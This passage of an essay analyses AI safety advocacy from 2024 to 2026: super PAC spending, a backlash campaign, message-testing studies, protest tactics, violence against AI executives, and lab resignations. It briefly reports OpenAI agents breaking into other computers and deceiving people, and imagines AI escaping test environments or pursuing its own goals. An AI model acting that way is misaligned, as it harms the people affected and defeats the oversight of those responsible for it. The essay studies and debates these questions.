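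The link between advocacy and Leading the Future is weaker. The network launched weeks after the Senate killed the moratorium, and it wants a single, light set of federal rules that would override state laws. The timing suggests that its backers turned to elections after losing in the Senate. But they also had a model in Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry that spent heavily in the 2024 elections to punish critics and reward friends. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the AI super PACs as part of a wave of Fairshake imitators. The industry had plenty of other reasons to spend. By its own count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and few of those can have been about extinction.

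Safety advocacy affected whom Leading the Future targeted. Its biggest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where it opposed Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1m against him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, the rival network that Anthropic supports, spent about $15m for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future an ally.

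The victory also seems to have lost Leading the Future some support. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second gift of $25m after many of his company's employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Counter-mobilisation, in which opponents organise against a campaign that threatens them, can itself provoke people to organise. Public First, for example, started months after Leading the Future in order to oppose it. Any assessment that treats the industry's spending as a harm of safety advocacy should also include the donors and staff whom that spending turned against the industry.

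### The backlash of September 2026

A more personal campaign began after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days later. Johnston (2026), writing from the safety side for the newsletter Model Republic, tried to trace it in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts attacking safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Some of these attacks were old, but each became much more common straight after Coxon resigned.

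Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake in the outcome, including Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House. He concludes that the critics, who accuse safety groups of running a paid influence campaign, could be accused of the same thing. He also found that commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who think the fears are hype.

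The tweets show who was posting and when, but they are weaker evidence of coordination. Johnston chose the accounts because they were pushing the attacks, so the sample can't show what share of all criticism of AI safety came from people tied to the industry. He didn't analyse accounts on his own side in the same way. Any large news story makes people who already agree with each other post at the same time, and safety advocates probably tweeted more that week too.

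The critics say the warnings serve the companies issuing them. An article on dossier.today, the site that had attacked Humans First, argues that Amodei and Altman want to form a cartel. It says they raced ahead while the market was open and now propose outside monitors and government controls that smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply with. It also says that the proposed evaluators belong to the same San Francisco circle as the labs, and that a global regulator would have to bargain with China at America's expense. Vice President JD Vance similarly asked why the biggest AI companies were begging for regulation, and suggested it might be a Trojan horse.

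This objection is partly reasonable. Big companies have often welcomed rules that hurt their smaller competitors more, and Hawley, who wants stricter rules, also refused to let the labs help write them or exempt them from antitrust law. But whether the objection holds depends on the rule. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out almost every start-up. Hawley's liability bill would hit whoever builds the agents that do the most damage. The companies that the article praises for standing up to the doomers include Nvidia and Palantir, which are both large. And while OpenAI's chief executive was calling for restraint, its president was funding Leading the Future, which would have worked against any plan to use the warnings to capture the market.

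thezvi offers another reply. If labs wanted to frighten people into regulating them, they wouldn't discourage their own staff from talking about extinction. This isn't conclusive, since a company may want to spread a message and still control who delivers it. Whatever the labs' motives are, they also tell us little about how dangerous the technology is.

According to the article on dossier.today, the campaign "has backfired" by provoking a powerful coalition to oppose it. Its author had an interest in persuading advocates that they were losing. Leading the Future was already a year old, and Trump had opposed AI regulation since taking office, so the warnings intensified existing opposition more than they created it. In September the White House joined in more openly, reposting a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". If posts like that sway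 Republican voters, advocates will have lost support by provoking the White House. Pew's last survey by party was in June, too early to show whether this has happened.

### What the money bought

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, a much bigger victory than almost anyone had predicted. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide that uses official records of spending for and against candidates, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs before the elections at $72.3m. Stan gives a higher total of $79m across 68 races, and the two largest networks claim to have spent about $117m between them, perhaps because they include spending that doesn't appear in those records.

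Of the $72.3m Gage counted, $27.9m came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4m from groups that want more. So the fear that an angry industry would outspend its critics didn't come true in 2026. But the larger sum also included plenty of AI money, and not all of that sum came from people worried about extinction. Gage separates Public First from two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which care more about who controls AI than about whether anyone can control it. Teachers' unions partly fund Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make it embarrassing for politicians to take AI money.

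| Network | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed 48 candidates, mostly in safe seats | 41 elected, with two races uncalled at the time |
| Public First | Backed 17 candidates | 10 elected |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed 6 candidates | All 6 lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed 5 candidates | All 5 lost |

Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it spent money on, including a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina, where the Democrat called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The table, which combines figures from NDTV Profit and Gage, could still make the super PAC look successful. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that small gifts to candidates who are certain to win reward friends and raise a super PAC's overall success rate. Fairshake, for example, won all 74 of the races where its candidate was already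 a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The populists' perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats involved only ten people, nine of them Republicans. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing in such a bad year for their party, regardless of any AI-related spending. If their races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time (0.8^9). But the same national mood affected every race, which makes it considerably more likely that all nine would lose. A fair test would compare these nine with similar Republicans whom no AI group had targeted, and I know of no such comparison.

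Public First's results followed party lines. Most of the Democrats it backed won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote much of Colorado's AI law, while most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, the Republican it supported, Scott Singer, lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by the industry's network, Leading the Future. A Democratic wave like this makes it very hard to tell what the money did, because the results would have been the same if neither network had spent anything.

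Primaries avoid this problem, since all the candidates belong to one party. But by Sledge's count, nearly half of the $50.7m that the two networks spent on primaries went to one race, which Bores lost. The side that spent more lost that race, which is a reason to doubt that money decides primaries, though one race can't prove that it doesn't.

Campaign spending can also influence candidates without changing who wins. A candidate who sees what happened to Bores may decide to say nothing about AI, which wouldn't show up in a count of victories. But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Candidates who benefit from the spending may also not keep supporting the donors' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2m on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and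 had by then come out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

It isn't clear that AI decided many votes. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but more said the same of government corruption and the cost of living. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI swung some local contests but not the election as a whole. He still expects the result to make strong AI laws much more likely. Safety advocates may therefore benefit from a victory they did little to bring about.

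### Data centres and the price of allies

Voters were clearest about data centres, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by Gage's count. Leicht predicted in 2025 that grievances like these would take over an AI safety movement, and on numbers alone he seems to have been right. But "takeover" suggests that other people seized something safety groups had started. People were fighting data centres over electricity bills and noise without the safety field's help, and would have continued. It makes more sense to ask whether safety groups changed their own message to suit these allies.

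Leicht gave an example in *The Flood* (July 2026). In June, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had published a draft House bill that would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and strengthen the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would override many state AI laws, for three years according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Leicht, prominent safety groups rejected the draft outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements linked the override to murders and school shootings and left out the bill's safety measures.

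Leicht thinks these groups made two defensible choices. They wanted to defeat early deals because they expected better offers as the public grew more worried about AI. They had also joined a very broad alliance to beat the 2025 moratorium, with child safety groups, unions and populists who would never trade away state laws for rules about frontier models. But he complains that safety groups can no longer easily make such a trade themselves. A politician who cares about safety but would give industry something in return may conclude that proposing new ideas only brings hostile advertisements. Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and that it was never likely to pass.

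Leicht worries more about how frontier lab employees will spend their money. Many are about to become rich when their companies go public, and some will want to spend on AI policy. Only a few safety organisations in Washington could take large sums, and most of them use similar tactics. Leicht expects that giving large sums to those few would make opponents angrier and raise suspicion, and might make candidates avoid the subject. He wants donors to fund a wider range of groups, including some that could appeal to Republicans or would accept a compromise. In many of the attacks that Johnston collected two months later, critics told people to follow the money. That fits Leicht's warning, although David Sacks had made the same accusation in 2025, long before these employees had any windfall to spend.

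The history of Trahan's bill is mixed evidence. She and Obernolte introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act, so the advertisements hadn't deterred either of them. On 19 November she released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, which is close to what the safety groups had demanded. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI, which addresses a worry about losing control and has little to do with electricity bills. The safety groups' decision to wait seems to have worked, but Trahan changed the bill two weeks after her party won the House, and the election may have mattered far more than the advertisements.

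Trahan could lose Obernolte as a partner over these improvements. He hasn't agreed to them, and she may go ahead without him. Some Republicans would welcome stronger state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who is preparing his own AI safety bill, called three years of federal override "a lifetime in AI". But Fiefia has no vote in Congress. Even if all 56 members of the new Democratic majority in the Senate support the bill, it will need four Republican votes to reach 60, and then Trump's signature.

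## Which messages and which messengers help or harm the cause

Advocates who need votes from both parties have to decide which danger to talk about. People in the AI safety field mostly want new laws because they fear extinction. They could argue for some of the same laws by saying that AI threatens jobs, helps hackers or harms children, which many more voters already worry about. In 2023 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, argued in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* that using these other arguments could do more harm than good. He later added two notes saying that his views had changed.

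### A law that misses the danger

In a scenario Samin imagines, advocates persuade a government to pass a law on AI that helps people make biological weapons and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI spends $2bn on preventing jailbreaks, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Both companies comply with the law, but they keep training bigger models until a system starts pursuing its own goals and everyone dies.

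To prevent this, the advocates would have to go back to the same officials and ask for a much stricter law. The officials would have to accept that there was a worse danger than the ones they had dealt with, and forgive the advocates for worrying about it all along without saying so. Having expected to enjoy AI's economic benefits once jailbreaks stopped, they would now be told to wait for an unrelated reason. By then, many people might be attached to the existing law. Samin therefore wants advocates to explain extinction risk before they propose a particular rule, because officials who understand the danger can help to improve the rule.

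Samin also worries about campaigners who make claims outside their expertise. One group's website claimed that criminals would more likely than not use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and make society collapse. Samin thought a security expert would tell any official who asked that this was wrong, since software companies can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first, and criminals have little to gain from a broken internet. The group made some changes after he spoke to them. Coalitions make such mistakes more likely. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that safety people and the broader anti-AI groups disagree about something as basic as how much data centres' water use matters.

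Samin's essay makes a complaint about honesty and predicts that a modest law would make a strict one harder to get. One commenter pointed out that advocates can easily meet the complaint by asking for a law against jailbreaks and saying in the same meeting that they also fear extinction. The prediction is more difficult to judge. Another commenter expected the opposite, because even a flawed law would get politicians used to treating AI as an unsafe industry.

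Samin replied to this commenter that researchers were nowhere near solving alignment, so a delay of a few months would save nobody. The commenter answered with a rough calculation, assuming an 80% chance that AI improves slowly enough for smaller disasters to come first, and that modest rules work half the time in that case and never otherwise. Modest rules would then work 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), compared with 5% for a bolder strategy that is equally likely to work in either case. If Samin is right about alignment, 50% is far too high, but modest rules would still do better unless their chance of working in the slow case fell below about 6%. However, the commenter treated the two strategies as separate, which leaves out Samin's main fear that modest rules would spoil the chances of strict ones.

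American laws have been easier to change than he feared. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one after two years. Trahan's bill in Congress became stricter within months, but it was still a draft. Neither case shows what happens when advocates go back to officials to raise a danger they had kept quiet about.

### A warning nobody acts on

Other advocates think the greater risk is a true warning that fails to move people. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction, but he told Transformer that campaigners should take "side roads" to that subject, starting with people who are worried about their children or about a data centre near their homes. He thinks campaigners who refuse to do this are "not getting anywhere". Transformer similarly argues that common worries about jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance connect to the field's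 fears about losing control of AI.

Some of these worries are much closer to the alignment problem than others. An accountant who loses her job to an AI system is complaining about a system that does what its owner wants, and a retraining scheme might satisfy her without making anyone safer from misaligned AI. A parent who asks why a company can't stop its chatbot from encouraging a teenager to self-harm is much closer, because the company probably didn't want that behaviour and still couldn't reliably prevent it. Cyberattacks are closer still if the attacker is an AI agent that has escaped its test environment.

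A single victim's story can also do more for a cause than a general warning, but campaigners sometimes give such cases too much credit. Waging Nonviolence (2025) says that activists used the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had misidentified, to force cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020. His case may have helped campaigns elsewhere.

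Some campaigners use both messages together. In February 2026, PauseAI UK organised a march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned about AI's existing harms, and the two groups were represented in equal numbers. About 300 people came, which PauseAI UK called the largest protest ever devoted to AI risks. Around the same time, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison gives some idea of how many people each cause can reach, though signing a petition takes far less effort than marching.

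### Which themes people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk did slightly better with people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

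Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their method doesn't fully support that conclusion, because respondents had to call one of the four messages the least compelling even if they found all four convincing. A message could therefore persuade everyone and still come last. People may also find a message compelling without acting on it. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the issue as political, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme with the highest score might therefore produce fewer calls to Congress than its score suggests.

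Behaviour would be better evidence. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from a British group that studies protest movements, proposed experiments on about 1,600 people. The group's British trial in March 2026 had 3,467 participants and measured how willing they were to act after reading about different harms. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Extinction came last in both countries, but job losses did much worse in Britain, where they were tested against environmental harm, a theme the American test had left out.

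Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion in 1983, even though its subject was just as deadly. Their explanation is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, the problem is more that people had nothing comparable to picture for AI than that extinction is frightening.

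Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a message-testing firm ran just after the break-in at Hugging Face. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. In late July, the script supported its warning of catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, the firm replaced these statements with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into other computers and deceiving people. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both liberals and conservatives.

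But it gives no sample size or scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think applied to them, with a claim that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. The story may therefore not explain the whole result, though the result is what we would expect if people had mainly lacked a concrete example.

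Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is the easy, shallow support that Samin warned about. But the policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a way for companies to switch their systems off in a crisis, all of which could help against a rogue AI. A law can therefore help against a danger that its supporters don't believe in, provided that someone who does believe in it has written the details.

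### Who should deliver the warning

Campaigners often cite the lab chiefs' authority, as García Martínez did with some success when she briefed British parliamentarians. The July script's failure with American conservatives suggests that this tactic works less well on them, and they may share Vance's suspicion that the companies want regulation for their own benefit. A campaigner could quote Altman to a member of the House of Lords and tell a Republican voter the story of the break-in, since both are true.

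Sherman wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities. Akshyae Singh co-founded an eight-week programme that trains people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s that found respected people in a community influenced voters more than the mass media did. That is a reason to try Singh's and Sherman's approach. However, none of the message tests described here gave the same words to different speakers, so they cannot measure how much the messenger matters.

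Wilson, who supports a mass movement for AI safety, came closest to testing an appeal to expert opinion. He asked 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, to each read one of four short texts. The texts were a report of what experts fear, an explanation of how AI might pursue its goals too literally, a comparison of people to a child who employs adults, and a story about gradually losing control. After reading for about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. The story scored highest on average and the text on literal goals lowest, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

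The 79% is also hard to interpret. Wilson asked people how the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after, and he had no comparison group that read about something else. Someone who has just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. He describes the effect on concern as moderate (Cohen's f = 0.228), but that figure measures how much the four texts differed in their effect, and would be close to zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount.

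Nate Soares tested his own message on a Harvard audience in March 2026, as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). In surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised objections for about 35, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

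People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by three. Self-described experts lowered theirs by four points, though only two of the ten changed their answers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimates were extremely high before it started. There was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the people who reported the result. Still, 29 people raised their estimates and only six lowered them, which suggests that Soares's bluntness didn't drive away many people who were willing to listen.

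People who reject the warning about extinction often accept that AI could be harmful in other ways. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and 26% disagreed. Of the reasons people gave for disagreeing, 23.4% were rejections of the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many others said different threats were more urgent. An advocate who only argues that extinction is possible will not answer that second objection.

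### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Researchers who study bias, deepfakes and other existing problems have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from those problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three experiments on 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines about existential risk, about AI's immediate harms or about its benefits, or to read none. The table shows how people who read about existential risk differed from those who read nothing.

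| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance after correcting for Hoes and Gilardi's many comparisons. The headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a small effect. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was a fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought those harms would be. This fall narrowly missed the usual standard for significance in May and disappeared in June, when more people took part.

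This is strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about governments. A ministry has limited staff and money, so it could move staff from work on bias to work on extinction risk even if no citizen changed their mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, and cites Hoes and Gilardi's result alongside the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

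Another version of the complaint is that warnings create hype, which attracts investment and gives technology executives prominence, and that this crowds out work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps in this argument. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the fear didn't cause the investment. Even if warnings did bring in money, that needn't have made anyone less able to deal with bias. The paper accepts that executives who argue for self-regulation could distract from current harms. That would be an objection to the executives' lobbying, which campaigners for a halt also oppose.

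### The backfire effect in psychology

A warning might also make sceptics more sceptical. Political psychologists call something close to this the backfire effect. *When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, reported the experiment that gave the effect its name. Students read a mock news article in which President Bush suggested that Iraq might have passed on weapons of mass destruction. Some also read a correction, which said an official report had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed the weapons. A correction about the effects of Bush's tax cuts had a similar result.

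Later researchers struggled to replicate the effect. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that reliably made people believe the false claim more strongly. People usually moved at least a little towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that the effect was rare and couldn't explain why political misbeliefs last so long. More often, corrections wear off, or change what people believe about a fact without changing whom they support.

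So campaigners have little reason to fear that stating the evidence clearly will make most sceptics more sceptical. But these experiments corrected claims about the past, and a warning about extinction is a forecast on which experts disagree, so the results may not fully apply.

They also provide almost no evidence about strategic backfire, where outreach sets back the advocate's own goal. A campaign could persuade everyone who hears it and still backfire strategically, for example if it convinced a general that AI was dangerous and he decided to build it first. It could also succeed despite offending a third of its audience, if another third then voted for a treaty. The claim that research has debunked the backfire effect concerns how individuals respond to facts, not whether a campaign provoked opposition from a super PAC.

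### When militants help moderates

Militant protest usually makes the protesters unpopular. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on experiments in which people identified less with extreme climate protesters and were less willing to support their group. The radical flank effect is the militants' effect on moderates in the same movement, who may gain support despite the backlash against the militants.

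Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how radical groups affect support for moderate groups in the same movement. Their 2022 study used two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and about another group whose tactics or demands were radical in some versions. The moderate group's description stayed the same throughout. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison and were easier to identify with. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

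Some evidence of the same effect comes from outside the laboratory. In November 2022, activists from the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample before the protests and the same people again afterward. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group not involved in the protests, rose from about 50% to about 53%. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But everyone in Britain could see the news, so there was no comparison group, and a UN climate summit was taking place at the same time.

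Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who worked on that study, told Transformer that militants can draw attention to an issue but can also damage a whole movement, particularly if they turn violent. She cited Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, as a success. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab, based on its research, credits the group with drawing so much attention to insulation that more moderate groups were able to win policy changes.

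Any benefit is likely to be small. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a British study, measured weak effects on people who had each read one article. Such effects might add up over many articles or fade before people read the next one. Over the same period, British attitudes to the environment moved away from what the activists wanted.

Violence can also reverse the effect. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by roughly two percentage points in presidential elections. Violence that protesters started probably lost the Democrats white votes in 1968, and it hurt moderates by moving public concern from civil rights towards law and order.

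### PauseAI, Stop AI and the flank effect

PauseAI and Stop AI differ in their tactics, which is what mattered in Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's experiments. PauseAI has a radical demand, a worldwide halt, but its tactics are mild, since it forbids its members to do anything illegal. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. If the experiments apply to AI, Stop AI's blockades might make a proposal for audits look moderate, but PauseAI's demand won't do much to produce that effect.

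The comparison also depends on the public recognising the more moderate group. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25. Few Americans could name an AI safety organisation, and Singh says that most people's response to the field is "Who are you guys?" Someone who has never heard of METR can't think better of it because of a blockade, and may instead come to associate concern about AI with blockades. Officials who can already tell the groups apart are more likely to make the comparison, although Leicht doubts that even they will distinguish between organisations with the same funders.

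In November 2025, a threat allegedly made by a senior member of Stop AI led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence afterwards. Such a threat is unlikely to help moderates the way a blockade might, because it shifts attention to the safety of lab staff. It could also make those staff less willing to listen to anyone who criticises their employer.

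Five months later, early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reported these allegations before any trial. Within two days, police had also arrested two people for shooting at the same house. They released both while they investigated, and neither had any reported connection to Moreno-Gama.

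Moreno-Gama's known ties to the AI safety movement are loose. He wrote online about extinction risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on PauseAI's public chat server. His username there was "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". These reports contain no evidence that anyone in the group helped him or knew what he was planning.

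Transformer suggests that the attack was a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action. It points out that climate activists warned of disaster for decades without the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. But most people expect climate change to do its damage over decades, so a frightened person has time to vote and campaign. Someone who expects everyone to die within a few years may feel there isn't time. The suspect had also found a peaceful organisation to talk to, and if the allegations are true, that didn't stop him. We can't count the people such groups did steer away from violence.

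The public reaction to the attack suggests that campaigning on everyday grievances may not be safer than warning about extinction. People in the AI field quickly condemned the attack, but many strangers on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or approved, some under their full names. One asked where to contribute to a bail fund. Transformer compares this to the admiration that some young people expressed for Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive. Fear of extinction may have motivated the attacker, but few of the commenters mentioned it, and they seemed to be angry at billionaires. Online comments come from people who chose to post them, however, so they don't show what share of the public agreed.

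The closest thing to a measurement of the attack's effect is Pew's survey of June 2026, two months later. Overall concern had hardly changed since 2023, so the attack doesn't seem to have made worry about AI disreputable. But Pew asks about AI in daily life. To find out whether the attack hurt moderates, a pollster would have had to ask the same people about AI safety groups before and after the attack, as Ostarek and colleagues did with Friends of the Earth.

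Organisations can at least make it easier for the public to tell them apart. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement. Transformer reported that podcast clips then surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the labs to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down. The centre parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him.

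## What happened at the labs when staff resigned or acted together

When a researcher resigns from a frontier lab, the lab loses their work, and they may also tell outsiders what they saw there. In the best-known departures since 2024, what the person said had more visible effects than the loss of their work, which is hard to detect, although arguments about quitting usually focus on the lost work.

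### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he thought his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

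Jan Leike resigned in mid-May, the same week as Ilya Sutskever. The two had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a phrase that NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) quotes. OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

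That same week, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the exit terms in Vox. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them. Within about a week, OpenAI had released most former staff from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. No other departure described here led to such a quick and definite change. But people had left OpenAI for years without changing the terms. This time someone had refused to sign, and a reporter had obtained the documents. OpenAI also had to compete for researchers, who would not have liked the terms.

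The change left other restrictions in place. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a public letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signers wanted the companies to promise never to ban criticism about risk.

None of this visibly slowed OpenAI down, and its safety work may have suffered. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* described the dissolved team as one of OpenAI's most high-profile safety teams. People who fear evaporative cooling could cite this case, because OpenAI lost its most worried leaders and then closed their team. But if Leike was right about the computing power, the team was already in trouble, and he might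 not have been able to do the work even if he had stayed. OpenAI gave his duties to John Schulman, one of its founders, who left less than three months later for Anthropic, the competitor Leike had also joined.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked in commodities before moving to Silicon Valley. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he thought was more open about safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his worries with his managers after the Hugging Face break-in and considered a safety job, but felt that even that would make him "complicit in the race". Before leaving he met Kokotajlo, who told him he was right to quit. Their meeting was the kind of private outreach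 that critics of the labs recommend, though Coxon seems to have largely made up his mind by then.

An Anthropic researcher announced his resignation on X on 8 September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that the researcher thought OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

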